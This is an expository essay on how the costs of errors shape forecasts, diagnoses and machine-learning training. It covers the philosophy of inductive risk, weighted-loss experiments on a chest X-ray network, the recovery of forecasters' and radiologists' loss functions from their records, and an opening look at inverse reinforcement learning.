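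The first two planners would write the same number if the distribution were symmetric. For example, if the length of stay followed a bell curve with a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of 3, the median would also be 10, so both would write 10, while the third would write 13.8. From a long record of symmetric cases, an observer could therefore infer that the third planner fears underestimates more than overestimates, but could not distinguish the first two.

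Even the probability a forecaster reports can depend on how her errors are penalized. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of rain, and her penalty is the absolute difference between the probability she reports and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). If she reports *a*, her expected penalty is 0.2 × (1 − *a*) + 0.8 × *a*, or 0.2 + 0.6*a*, which is smallest when she reports 0. If the penalty is the squared difference instead, her best report is 0.2.

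### Can a scientist leave the costs to someone else?

Philosophers of science argued in the 1950s about whether scientists can do their job without making value judgments. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that they cannot. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

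Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We should want to be much surer about the drug. By the threshold formula, if wrongly accepting the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the probability that it is safe must be above 99.9%. If the two errors are equally bad for the buckles, a probability above 50% is enough. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously framed the question this way.

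Rudner thought that scientists make value judgements whether they notice them or not. Statisticians who use a 5% significance level, for instance, accept a certain risk of error by convention, often without asking whether it suits the case. Rudner thought objectivity requires being precise about these judgements, and he did not mean to excuse bias.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement about how bad an error would be, but drew the opposite conclusion, that accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's job. He thought scientists should give the probabilities of hypotheses and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

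Jeffrey's main reason is that a hypothesis alone doesn't determine how bad it would be to get it wrong. Take the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Wrongly accepting it would be terrible if the vaccine were for children and less so if it were for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which. The problem is greater for a scientific law, because people will rely on it in countless decisions with very different stakes. No single threshold could suit all these decisions, but a probability is useful in every one. In a footnote, Jeffrey also gives a general rule for choosing between two acts. For each hypothesis, one multiplies its probability by the difference in value between the two acts if it is true, then adds up the results. With two hypotheses, this reduces to the threshold formula.

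Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 0.2 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.2, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgement. This is not very convincing as it stands. On the standard picture, a person can have a credence of 0.2 in rain without accepting any claim about that credence. The objection is stronger when applied to a published probability, because the scientist had to choose data, a statistical model and a number of decimal places. Jeffrey did not claim that the proposal was fully satisfactory.

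Isaac Levi argued that scientists need ethical values to decide how to act but not to decide what to believe, where they can consider simplicity and explanatory power instead. Gregor Betz argued that scientists can largely avoid ethical judgements by suitably hedging their claims.

Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the risk of error also brings ethical values into earlier stages of research, when scientists choose methods, describe data and interpret results. In some of Douglas's examples, pathologists had to classify slides of rat liver for studies of dioxins, a family of toxic pollutants. Douglas later advised scientists, in a passage that *Inductive Risk* quotes, to weigh the possible social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

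This is a problem for Jeffrey. Suppose that, of 100 slides, 10 certainly show a tumour, 70 certainly do not, and each of the other 20 has a 20% chance of showing one. The expected number of tumours is 14, but a pathologist with a threshold of 10% will count 30, and one with a threshold of 50% will count 10. A statistician who receives only the counts may make no ethical judgement of her own when she reports the probability that the chemical is harmful, but that probability will still depend on a pathologist's view of which errors are worse.

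Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas and another philosopher, Torsten Wilholt, have failed to refute Jeffrey's and Levi's objections. The pathologist could, after all, have recorded a probability for each slide. That would have avoided the problem in my simple example, but real research involves many such choices, and nobody records a probability for all of them.

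Jeffrey's proposal is good practical advice for the doctor with an AI adviser, even if it does not fully settle the philosophical question. If she asks for a probability and applies her own threshold, the adviser's weighting of the possible errors can no longer decide the verdict directly, though it may still have affected the probability.

### What to look up and when to stop

An agent's objectives can affect whether it looks for more evidence. The doctors with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 would both send home the patient at 0.05. Suppose a scan could settle the matter, and both doctors count ordering it as a loss of 0.2 units, a fifth of the loss from a false alarm. Without the scan, the first doctor has a 5% chance of a miss, which she counts as a loss of 9 units. Her expected loss is 0.45, so the scan is worth ordering. The second doctor counts a miss as a loss of only 1 unit, so his expected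 loss is 0.05 and the scan is not worth ordering.

Two doctors start with the same file and the same credence of 0.05 that the patient has pneumonia, and at that point they would give the same verdict. The first then orders a scan, which will move her credence to 0 or 1, while the second's stays at 0.05. In one case in twenty, she will find pneumonia in a patient he would have sent home. Neither has reasoned badly or let wishes distort the evidence. If they talked, she could show him the scan and they would agree again, as one would expect from Aumann's theorem. But an observer who knew only that they had received the same file might attribute the difference to skill.

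Jeffrey found the same structure in Plato's dialogue *Meno*. Meno argues that it is useless to inquire into what one does not know. Socrates replies in part that we will be better and braver for believing that we ought to inquire. Jeffrey reads this as a claim about expected utility, that knowledge is valuable enough to make inquiry worth trying even if it will probably fail. In his illustrative table, knowledge is worth 1,000 units, so inquiry is rational even if the chance that knowledge is obtainable is as low as 0.001. At that chance, someone who valued knowledge less would not inquire.

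Thinking also takes time and effort, so the consequences of a mistake affect when a reasoner stops as well as what she looks up. If one person checks a tax return three times and another checks it once, they may differ only in how much they fear a fine. On this account, two reasoners with the same information available but different objectives should often end up using different information.

### What a loss function teaches a machine

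In machine learning, the training loss can have a similar effect, because it determines which changes in a system's predictions count as improvements. Boge's *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, a paper for the Philosophy of Science Association's 2026 meeting, extends the debate about values in science to training losses. Boge asks whether the objectives researchers give machine-learning systems match the ultimate aim of the research, which might be truth, knowledge or understanding.

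Researchers sometimes knowingly accept a mismatch between what a system is trained to do and what they want to understand. The developers of AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, trained it mainly to get the positions of atoms right. Its loss function did not require it to represent how a protein folds, which biologists also want to understand. Boge does not find this very troubling, because accurate structures are valuable and there is some evidence that AlphaFold2 learned something about the physics of folding anyway.

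Boge is more worried about mismatches that nobody intended. Particle physicists trained networks called autoencoders to compress images of particle jets and then reconstruct them. They hoped that a network trained on familiar jets would reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, and so reveal new physics, and in early tests this seemed to work. But when Finke and colleagues trained the network on the images that had served as anomalies, it failed to flag the originally familiar ones as anomalous. The early tests had worked because the anomalous images were more complex. They traced the problem to the loss function, mean squared error. Reconstructing bright pixels reduced this error fastest, so the network had mainly learned to reconstruct those. A physicist who saw only the early successes could easily have believed that the network was detecting what she was looking for.

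### One network, three loss functions

These cases don't isolate the effect of how much each kind of error counts. To do that, one could train the same system on the same data several times and change only the weight given to each kind of error. *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025) does this with CheXNeXt, an influential neural network that detects diseases in chest X-rays. The study used 112,120 X-rays, about 1.3% of which were labeled "pneumonia".

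The network gave each X-ray a score, a, between 0 and 1. Its training penalty was −β × log(a) if the X-ray was labeled as pneumonia and −(1 − β) × log(1 − a) if it was not. Caplin and colleagues set the weight β to 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99, so that errors on pneumonia cases counted about 2.3, 9 or 99 times as much as errors on other cases. They trained the network about 400 times with each weight and averaged the scores to separate the effect of the weight from the randomness of training.

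With β at 0.5, the penalty is proportional to the logarithmic one that rewards honest reporting, so the best score is simply the probability of pneumonia. A higher weight makes it best to exaggerate. If the probability given what the network has learned is γ, the best score is

a = βγ / (1 − β − γ + 2βγ)

This looks complicated, but it just multiplies the odds of pneumonia by β/(1 − β).

| Weight on pneumonia (β) | Odds multiplied by | Best score when the probability is 20% |
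|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 96% |

The network's scores followed this formula closely. With the weight at 0.99, an X-ray with only the average 1.3% probability of pneumonia should get a score of 56%. A radiologist who read that score as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk, and if she compared networks trained with different weights, she might think they disagreed about the patient. Someone who knows the weight can correct the score by dividing the odds by the factor that the weighting introduced. The researchers had the unusual advantage of knowing the weight because they had set the loss function themselves, whereas researchers who study human radiologists have to infer it.

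The weight of 0.9 corresponds to the doctor with the threshold of 0.1. A score based on that weight is above 50% exactly when the probability of pneumonia is above 10%, so saying "pneumonia" whenever the score is above 50% would reproduce her verdicts.

If exaggeration were the weight's only effect, networks trained with different weights would contain the same information once that was removed. Caplin and colleagues tested this with two economic models of learning.

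The first, *capacity-constrained learning*, is close to the common idea of how machine learning works. The network has a fixed set of things it could learn, and training picks whichever gives the lowest loss. If so, a network trained with a weight of 0.99 should do at least as well on the 0.99 loss as one trained with any other weight, even after the other network's scores are suitably converted. Instead, the network trained with the lowest weight, 0.7, did best on all three losses. The differences were small, about 0.1% on the 0.9 loss and 0.4% on the 0.99 loss, but systematic enough for Caplin and colleagues to reject the model (p = 0.001).

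The second model, *costly learning*, comes from research on human attention. It treats the network as if each way of learning carried a penalty in addition to the training loss, so the network may pass up useful information when the penalty is too large. These penalties need not correspond to computing time or electricity, but the model still makes a testable prediction. If we took what the network had learned under each of the three weights and reassigned it among them, the total penalty would stay the same. So if the original assignment was optimal, no reassignment should reduce the total training loss.

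The estimates satisfied this condition, so Caplin and colleagues could not reject costly learning. But when they resampled the data to measure the uncertainty, the condition held in only 53% of the samples. The experiment gives good evidence that the loss function changed what the network learned, but much weaker evidence that costly learning correctly describes how.

Software might behave as if learning were costly because programmers often let the loss determine how long training lasts or how large its steps are, as an earlier version of the paper, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), points out. For instance, a program may take smaller steps once the loss stops falling. Similarly, a person might put down a textbook once they are no longer learning much from it.

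### Training with the right costs can backfire

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, examines what this means for people who want a system to serve their objectives. It begins with a hospital that considers a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The obvious approach is to train a network with a loss function that has the same 99-to-1 ratio. The alternative is to train it with equal weights, so that it learns ordinary probabilities, and then adjust those probabilities for the hospital's ratio. For a single disease, this means multiplying the odds by 99.

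They compared the two approaches five times on each of several tasks and judged both by the hospital's 99-to-1 loss. For pneumonia, the network trained with the hospital's costs had an average loss of 0.805, compared with 0.749 for the one trained without them, about 7% lower. Training without the costs also gave a lower average loss for three other chest conditions and two sets of everyday images. The improvement ranged from 1.4% for infiltration, a kind of shadow on the lung, to 27% for pictures of cats. The effect on final verdicts was smaller. By the hospital's measure, their value rose about 6% for pneumonia but not at all for infiltration or an enlarged heart.

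Autor and colleagues explain this by dividing the network's task into learning and choosing what to report given what it has learned. The hospital's weights are right for choosing, but they can reduce how much the network gains from learning. Suppose the network can't yet tell whether an X-ray has a 20% or an 80% chance of showing pneumonia. With equal weights, the best scores in the two cases are 20% and 80%, so finding out changes the score a lot. With 99-to-1 weights, they are 96% and 99.7%. The network does nearly as well by giving a high score either way, so training does little to improve its ability to tell the cases apart.

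The hospital's costs still have to be included at some stage. When Autor and colleagues used the equal-weight network's probabilities without converting them, it did significantly worse than the network trained with the hospital's costs. The weighted loss might also work better than equal weighting where the early stages of learning are very easy, because it can give a stronger incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. The experiments covered only single classifications, not tasks that require a series of decisions.

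The doctor therefore can't reliably infer from how well a system's verdicts serve her whether it learned from a loss function like her own. In these experiments, the system that served the user better was often trained on a different loss function. The network trained on the hospital's own loss function served the hospital slightly worse than one trained without regard to it, because the first network had learned less about the X-rays.

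## Recovering a loss function from forecasts and diagnoses

The hospital in the last example knew its own loss function and wanted a system whose conclusions would keep that loss low. Economists who study a forecaster start instead with her forecasts and want to know how bad each kind of error was for her. For instance, a finance minister who reads that growth will be 2% would want to know whether the forecaster really expects 2%, or expects 2.5% and reports less to avoid overestimating growth.

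In *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences*, Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012) asked whether, in the best possible case, an observer could narrow the candidate loss functions to one, or whether several would fit the forecasts equally well. Economists call this a question of identification. In the best case, the forecaster always minimizes her expected loss, and the observer sees an endless series of her forecasts and knows the probability distribution behind each one.

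### What a record of verdicts can reveal

Lieli and Stinchcombe point out that an observer can't learn anything about a forecaster's loss function from how she turns information into credences, because on the standard picture that step doesn't depend on how bad her errors would be. The X-ray networks that learned different things under different losses are an exception. Only the step from credence to forecast is informative, so an observer who doesn't know the credence can't learn much from a single verdict. For example, a doctor who diagnoses pneumonia may have a low threshold for that diagnosis or may be almost certain.

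When the answer is yes or no, an observer can recover at most the threshold for answering yes, F/(F + M), and therefore the ratio of the loss from a false alarm, F, to the loss from a miss, M. The formula printed in Lieli and Stinchcombe's paper inverts this ratio, which would mean that a doctor more worried about misses would demand more evidence before diagnosing.

The observer can tell which of two candidate thresholds is right only from patients whose probabilities lie between them, as with the two doctors' thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5. To find an unknown threshold exactly, he needs patients whose probabilities come ever closer to it from both sides. If the doctor says "clear" at 0.12 and "pneumonia" at 0.15, for example, she counts a miss as between 5.7 and 7.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

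The observer can still learn something without knowing the doctor's credences, as long as they are accurate on average. Suppose 20% of her patients turn out to have pneumonia, and she diagnoses it in 50%. She gave every patient she diagnosed a probability of at least c, her threshold, so at least a fraction c of them had pneumonia. They make up half of all her patients, so c × 50% can't be more than 20%. That means c is at most 0.4, and she must count a miss as at least 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

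If she had diagnosed only 5%, the same reasoning would give a lower limit on her threshold. Even if all of those patients had pneumonia, the 95% she cleared would include the other 15% who had it, so the cleared patients' average probability of pneumonia would be at least 0.158. Her threshold would have to be at least that high, so she would count a miss as at most 5.3 times as bad as a false alarm. But if she had diagnosed exactly 20%, her threshold could be anything from 0 to 1. Lieli and Stinchcombe show that an observer can narrow these limits by calculating them separately for different groups of patients.

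### Different losses that always give the same forecast

Sometimes an observer can't tell two loss functions apart because he has only seen cases where they give the same forecast. The hospital planner who minimized squared error and the one who minimized absolute error would forecast the same number for every patient whose length of stay had a symmetric distribution, but a skewed case would separate them. Other pairs of loss functions are forecast-equivalent, meaning they give the same forecast in every situation, so no case could separate them.

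Some forecast-equivalent loss functions differ only trivially, for instance in scale or in a loss the forecaster suffers whatever she says, such as her sadness that a patient is ill. But Lieli and Stinchcombe give an example with three possible outcomes in which the difference is substantial. To make it concrete, suppose two doctors, Ruth and Omar, must grade each case of pneumonia as mild, moderate or severe, and their losses are as follows.

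| Grade given | Ruth's loss if truly mild / moderate / severe | Omar's loss if truly mild / moderate / severe |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 / 1 / 3 | 0 / 3 / 4 |
| Moderate | 1 / 0 / 2 | 3 / 0 / 1 |
| Severe | 3 / 2 / 0 | 4 / 1 / 0 |

Ruth thinks that confusing moderate with severe is twice as bad as confusing mild with moderate, while Omar thinks it is only a third as bad.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that a case is mild, moderate and severe. Ruth's expected loss is p₂ + 3p₃ if she says "mild", p₁ + 2p₃ if she says "moderate", and 3p₁ + 2p₂ if she says "severe". Since the probabilities add up to 1, her expected loss from "moderate" exceeds her expected loss from "mild" by

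(p₁ + 2p₃) − (p₂ + 3p₃) = p₁ − p₂ − p₃ = 2p₁ − 1

So she prefers "mild" to "moderate" exactly when p₁ is above 1/2. Similarly, the expected loss of "moderate" exceeds that of "severe" by 2(2p₃ − 1), so she prefers "severe" to "moderate" exactly when p₃ is above 1/2.

Omar's expected losses are 3p₂ + 4p₃ for "mild", 3p₁ + p₃ for "moderate" and 4p₁ + p₂ for "severe". His expected loss for "moderate" exceeds that for "mild" by 3(2p₁ − 1) and that for "severe" by 2p₃ − 1. These differences always have the same signs as Ruth's, though not the same sizes. Both doctors therefore choose the median grade, which is "mild" if the probability of mild is above 1/2, "severe" if the probability of severe is above 1/2, and "moderate" otherwise.

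This is because each doctor minimizes a distance, but on a different scale. Ruth's losses are the distances between grades if we put mild, moderate and severe at 0, 1 and 3 on a line. Omar's are the distances if we put them at 0, 3 and 4. Stretching parts of the line doesn't change which grade is the median, or which is at any other quantile. If a planner always gives the 0.9 quantile, infinitely many loss functions fit her forecasts perfectly.

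The difference between Ruth and Omar would matter if they faced another kind of decision. Suppose their hospital can buy one of two scanners. Each gets 10% of patients wrong, but the first confuses mild cases with moderate ones and the second confuses moderate cases with severe ones. Ruth's expected loss per patient is 0.1 with the first scanner and 0.2 with the second, while Omar's is 0.3 and 0.1. Because their objectives differ, Ruth would want the first scanner and Omar the second, even if they had agreed about every patient they ever graded.

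Lieli and Stinchcombe prove that such cases are rare exceptions. A loss function for three outcomes consists of six numbers, one for each possible error, so it is a point in a six-dimensional space. The exceptions form five-dimensional surfaces in that space, like sheets of paper in a room, and a point chosen at random would almost certainly not lie on any of them. For example, if Ruth counted confusing mild with severe as a loss of 4 instead of 3, we could recover her whole loss function, apart from its scale, from a varied enough record. Lieli and Stinchcombe prove a similar result for outcomes that can take any value in a range.

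The theorem guarantees that the record identifies every unexceptional loss function, but it assumes the record includes forecasts made under distributions close to every possible one, including distributions that rule some outcomes out. No real forecaster faces such a range. The exceptions are rare among all possible loss functions, but they include absolute error, which is one of the most popular.

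How much a forecaster reveals about her loss function also depends on the answers she is allowed to give. In *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019) consider a large family of loss functions, including squared error, for which the best forecast is always the mean. A forecaster with any of these losses who can report any number from 0 to 1 for a yes-or-no event will report her credence, so we can't tell from her answer which of the losses she has. If she has to say yes or no, her answer can depend on which loss she has. By their formula, she would need a probability of about 19% to say yes under one loss in the family and about 81% under another.

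Jeffrey's proposal therefore has a drawback for the doctor with an AI adviser. If she asks only for a probability, she can't see how the adviser weighs errors. To find out, she should ask for verdicts too.

### Biased or cautious?

Most research on real forecasters has started from the simpler question of whether their forecasts are rational. The usual tests assume that forecasters minimize squared error. A rational forecaster would then report the mean of her distribution, so her errors should average to zero, and nothing she knew at the time should predict them.

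Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, examined predictions of nominal US output growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that began in 1968. They used the 108 forecasters who had taken part at least 20 times. Ninety of these had predicted too little growth on average, and the average shortfall across all 108 was 0.6 percentage points a year. A standard test rejected unbiasedness at the 5% level for 29 of the 108, compared with about five expected by chance.

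Biased forecasts can come from a loss function that treats overpredictions and underpredictions differently, although many economists had concluded from results like these that forecasters are irrational. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and a forecaster knows this. She minimizes squared error but gives overpredictions 1.5 times the weight of underpredictions, perhaps because overpredictions would leave her clients with goods they couldn't sell. Her best forecast is 1.8%, below the mean of 2%. A pessimist who weights both errors equally, but wrongly thinks 3% growth has only a 40% chance, will also forecast 1.8%. An observer who looked only at their forecasts and the outcomes could not tell which forecaster was cautious and which was mistaken.

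A forecaster's mistaken beliefs can also cancel out the effect of her asymmetric loss function. If the cautious forecaster wrongly thought there was a 60% chance of 3% growth, she would announce 2% and pass a test for bias. Elliott and colleagues calculate that the standard test could miss very large biases this way.

They therefore allowed for asymmetry. In their model, the forecaster multiplies her squared error by α if she predicted too little and by 1 − α if she predicted too much, and the observer estimates α from her record. At the best forecast, the expected gain from moving slightly up equals the expected loss, so

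α × (average underprediction) = (1 − α) × (average overprediction)

where each average is over all her forecasts, counting an error in the other direction as zero. This makes α the share of her total error that comes from overpredictions. If she overpredicted by 40 points in all and underpredicted by 60, α is 0.4 and she gives overpredictions 1.5 times the weight.

Some value of α will fit the average bias of any forecaster who has erred in both directions, so the average alone can't show whether she is rational. Testing this requires other information she had when she made each forecast, such as her previous error. If she is rational and her loss function is fixed, the same α should fit her forecasts regardless of that information. A forecaster who seemed to fear overprediction after a good quarter and underprediction after a bad one would fail this test.

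When Elliott and colleagues tested rationality together with symmetric loss, they rejected the combination at the 5% level for between 19 and 56 of the 108 forecasters, depending on which information the test used. When they allowed asymmetry, the rejection rate was generally close to the 5% expected by chance. In two versions of the test, for example, they rejected rationality for seven forecasters and for five. Most of the estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5, so the biases could be explained by forecasters disliking predicting too much growth somewhat more than predicting too little.

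A smaller survey that records where forecasters work supports this explanation, but it covers so few people that the evidence is only suggestive. Academics have less reason than bankers or business economists to fear one kind of error more than the other, and their estimates of α were closer to 0.5. Elliott and colleagues rejected the combination of rationality and symmetric loss at the 10% level for none of the six academics, one of the 12 forecasters in industry and six of the 15 in banking.

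Elliott and colleagues also warn that their test has little power with such short records, so it would often fail to detect a forecaster who was using information badly. Their results show that a modest asymmetry could account for most of the apparent irrationality, but not that the forecasters were rational.

Lieli and colleagues showed that the condition used to estimate α fits many loss functions besides the one in the model. The condition is that, at the chosen forecast, the expected change in loss from moving the forecast slightly up or down is zero. Suppose we multiply the change in loss by a positive number that depends only on the forecast, such as 3 when the forecast is near 2% and 5 when it is near 4%. The expected change is still zero at the same forecast, but adding up the modified changes gives a loss function that can have a very different shape.

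For example, suppose three forecasters predict a budget deficit. The first one's loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, the second's is the distance between their squares, and the third's is the distance between their square roots. All three will forecast the median. If the deficit turns out to be 1% of national income, forecasts of 0% and 2% are equally bad for the first forecaster. For the second, 2% is three times as bad as 0%. For the third, 0% is about 2.4 times as bad as 2%. An estimate that α is 0.5 is therefore compatible with a symmetric loss and with strong asymmetry in either direction.

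Lieli and colleagues illustrated this with the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of France's budget deficit from 1980 to 2000, which Elliott and colleagues had studied earlier using absolute rather than squared errors. The estimate of α ranged from 0.33 to 0.46, depending on the assumed shape of the loss function. None of the estimates differed significantly from 0.5 at the 5% level, but the assumed shapes implied quite different attitudes to error. α is most safely read as indicating which quantile of the distribution the forecaster reports. To infer her loss from an error, an economist has to make a further assumption, such as that the loss depends only on the error's size and direction. Lieli and colleagues say that studies of this kind usually don't defend that assumption.

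### Asking forecasters for their probabilities

The pessimist and the cautious forecaster would be easy to tell apart if they also gave their probabilities. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, each forecaster gives a single number and also divides 100% probability among ranges such as "2% to 3%".

Lahiri, Liu and Wang (2025), in *On the Estimation of Forecaster Loss Functions Using Density Forecasts*, estimated loss functions by comparing forecasters' point forecasts with their own probabilities, without using the actual outcomes. The calculation is easy if a forecaster's loss is proportional to the size of her error, with a different rate in each direction. Suppose she announces 2.5% growth and her own probabilities imply a 60% chance of less than that. She has chosen the 0.6 quantile, so her loss from underpredicting must be 1.5 times her loss from overpredicting by the same amount.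 The method works even if her probabilities are badly wrong, and it allows her loss function to change from one survey to the next.

With surveys from 1968 to 2023, Lahiri and colleagues found that forecasters treated underpredicting real growth as worse than overpredicting it, and overpredicting inflation as worse than underpredicting it. Elliott and colleagues had found that forecasters treated overpredicting growth as worse. The two studies give different impressions of which errors forecasters wanted to avoid, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because Elliott and colleagues' main estimates were for growth before adjustment for inflation, and a tendency to underpredict inflation would lower those forecasts.

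The new method assumes that forecasters base their point forecasts on the probabilities they report, but there is reason to doubt this. Clements (2025), in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*, checked whether the two were compatible in surveys from 1981 to 2019. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of growth between 2% and 3%, 30% between 3% and 4%, and 20% between 4% and 5%, her mean must lie between 2.7% and 3.7%, wherever the probability falls within each range. For forecasts about two years ahead, 18% of the growth forecasts were above the highest possible mean and 5% were below the lowest. For inflation, 5% were above the highest and 16% were below the lowest.

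These gaps are mostly in the direction that Lahiri and colleagues' loss functions would predict. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, by Engelberg, Manski and Williams, also found that the single numbers tended to be favourable, and that people who gave favourable numbers in one survey tended to do so in later ones. A stable loss function would produce that pattern, but so would a habit of choosing a favourable number to present as the main forecast. Clements concludes that asymmetric loss does not explain the gaps. When the two forecasts conflicted, the probabilities were generally the inaccurate ones, which suggests that some forecasters may take less care over them than over the number people will quote.

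The doctor could use the same method on her AI adviser by asking it for a probability and a verdict on each case. Unlike the economists, she can invent as many patients as she likes and concentrate on those near the adviser's threshold. But she would also have to assume that the probability it reports is the one it uses to reach its verdict. If the adviser gives pneumonia a 20% probability and still diagnoses it, it may have a low threshold, or it may have produced the percentage separately from the verdict.

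### When lack of skill looks like caution

So far the observer has known the forecaster's probabilities, or at least assumed something about how good they were. When comparing doctors, an observer can easily mistake a difference in skill for a difference in objectives.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 emergency patients who have a chest X-ray have pneumonia. Nina and Paul both think a miss is 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, so they both diagnose pneumonia when its probability is above 13%. Nina reads X-rays perfectly, so she diagnoses it in only the 50 patients who have it. Paul can only sort the patients into 200 with a 20% chance of pneumonia and 800 with a 1.25% chance. He diagnoses it in all 200, of whom 40 have it, and misses the 10 cases among the other 800.

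Paul and Nina have identical loss functions, but Paul diagnoses four times as many patients because he is less skilled. An observer who assumed that they were equally skilled would wrongly conclude that he was much more afraid of missing a case. Less skill does not always lead to more diagnoses, however. A third radiologist who could learn nothing from X-rays would give every patient a 5% chance, which is below the threshold, and would diagnose nobody.

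Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, tried to separate the two explanations using data on real radiologists. They started with 5.5 million chest X-rays from US Veterans Health Administration emergency departments between 1999 and 2015, and after exclusions had about 4.7 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists. For each radiologist, they calculated the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia and the share missed, meaning patients who went home without the diagnosis but received it within the next ten days. They couldn't observe false alarms directly, because it is often impossible to tell whether a patient had pneumonia once they have taken antibiotics.

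A comparison like this is fair only if the radiologists see similar patients. In these hospitals, an X-ray usually went to whoever was on call when it needed reading. Chan and colleagues therefore compared radiologists at the same location, adjusting for the hour, day and month. They found that 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders strongly predicted whether a patient was diagnosed, but only weakly predicted whether the patient's radiologist was one who diagnosed often. At 44 of the 104 locations, patients' ages showed no significant imbalance between radiologists. The other characteristics were also well balanced at those locations, and the main result was even stronger there.

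The radiologists' diagnosis and miss rates varied a lot. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise his chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. For miss rates, the same comparison gives 0.2% and 1.8%.

If all the radiologists had been equally skilled and differed only in how they weighed errors, those who diagnosed more patients would have missed fewer cases, because an extra diagnosis can prevent a miss but can't cause one. But Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. Differences in loss functions alone can't produce that pattern, so the radiologists must have differed in skill, and the less skilled ones must have tended to diagnose more, as Paul does.

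This much follows without a detailed model of how radiologists think, but Chan and colleagues had to assume more to estimate each radiologist's skill and loss function. In their model, every patient has a hidden level of illness, which follows a bell curve, and has pneumonia if that level is above a certain point. The radiologist sees a noisy version of the level, and her skill is the correlation between the two. She diagnoses pneumonia whenever the level she sees is above a cutoff, which she chooses to minimize her expected loss.

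As a radiologist lowers her cutoff for diagnosing pneumonia, she catches more cases and raises more false alarms. For each level of skill, the possible combinations form a curve, and in the model the curves for different levels never cross. Once the researchers have estimated how common pneumonia is, a radiologist's diagnosis and miss rates place her at one point on one curve. The curve gives her skill, and its slope at that point gives her loss function. If she stops lowering her cutoff when catching one more case would mean 6.7 more false alarms, she must regard a miss as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

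That was about the average. The middle 80% of radiologists ranged from 5.6 to 7.9, so their loss functions were fairly similar. Their skill varied more, from a correlation of 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th.

| If all radiologists had the same... | Variation in diagnosis rates would fall by | Variation in miss rates would fall by |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 39% | 78% |
| Loss function | 29% | No significant change |

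The percentages for diagnosis rates don't add up to 100% because each is the effect of removing one source of variation while keeping the other. A smaller study, *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, shows a similar pattern in examiners who classified salivary gland tumours. The two least accurate were also the most inclined to call a tumour malignant.

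The figure of 6.7 is not a direct measure of what radiologists care about. The model assumes that each radiologist knows how skilled she is. If she is wrong about her own accuracy, she will choose the wrong cutoff for her loss function, and Chan and colleagues show that this looks exactly like having a different loss function. The model would also count fear of a lawsuit as a preference, even if she thought the patient would be better off without antibiotics.

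Skill may not be independent of objectives either. The more skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports, which suggests that some of their accuracy came from effort. A radiologist who cares more about getting the diagnosis right may be more accurate because she looks for longer, and the model's estimate of her skill would then partly reflect her objectives.

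## Recovering goals from choices and plans

The forecasters and radiologists gave one answer at a time. An agent that carries out a plan makes a series of choices, and each one affects the situation it will face next. An observer can therefore see what the agent gives up to reach a particular result. But the observer must now also work out whether the agent does something for its own sake or for what it leads to.

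### From behaviour to reward

In the usual model of such an agent, at each step it is in some state s and takes an action a, and these together determine how likely each next state is. The reward function, r(s, a), gives a score for taking each action in each state. The agent tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r(s₀, a₀) + δ × r(s₁, a₁) + δ² × r(s₂, a₂) + …

The subscripts count steps, and δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so rewards count for less the later they come.

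In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm looks for a good policy, or rule for choosing actions. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy, or a record of it, and looks for the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for this and identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, a reward of zero everywhere always fits. Every action is then equally good, so whatever the agent does is optimal.

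Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule of thumb excludes the zero reward, but an agent's behaviour may be only slightly better than the alternatives under its real objective.

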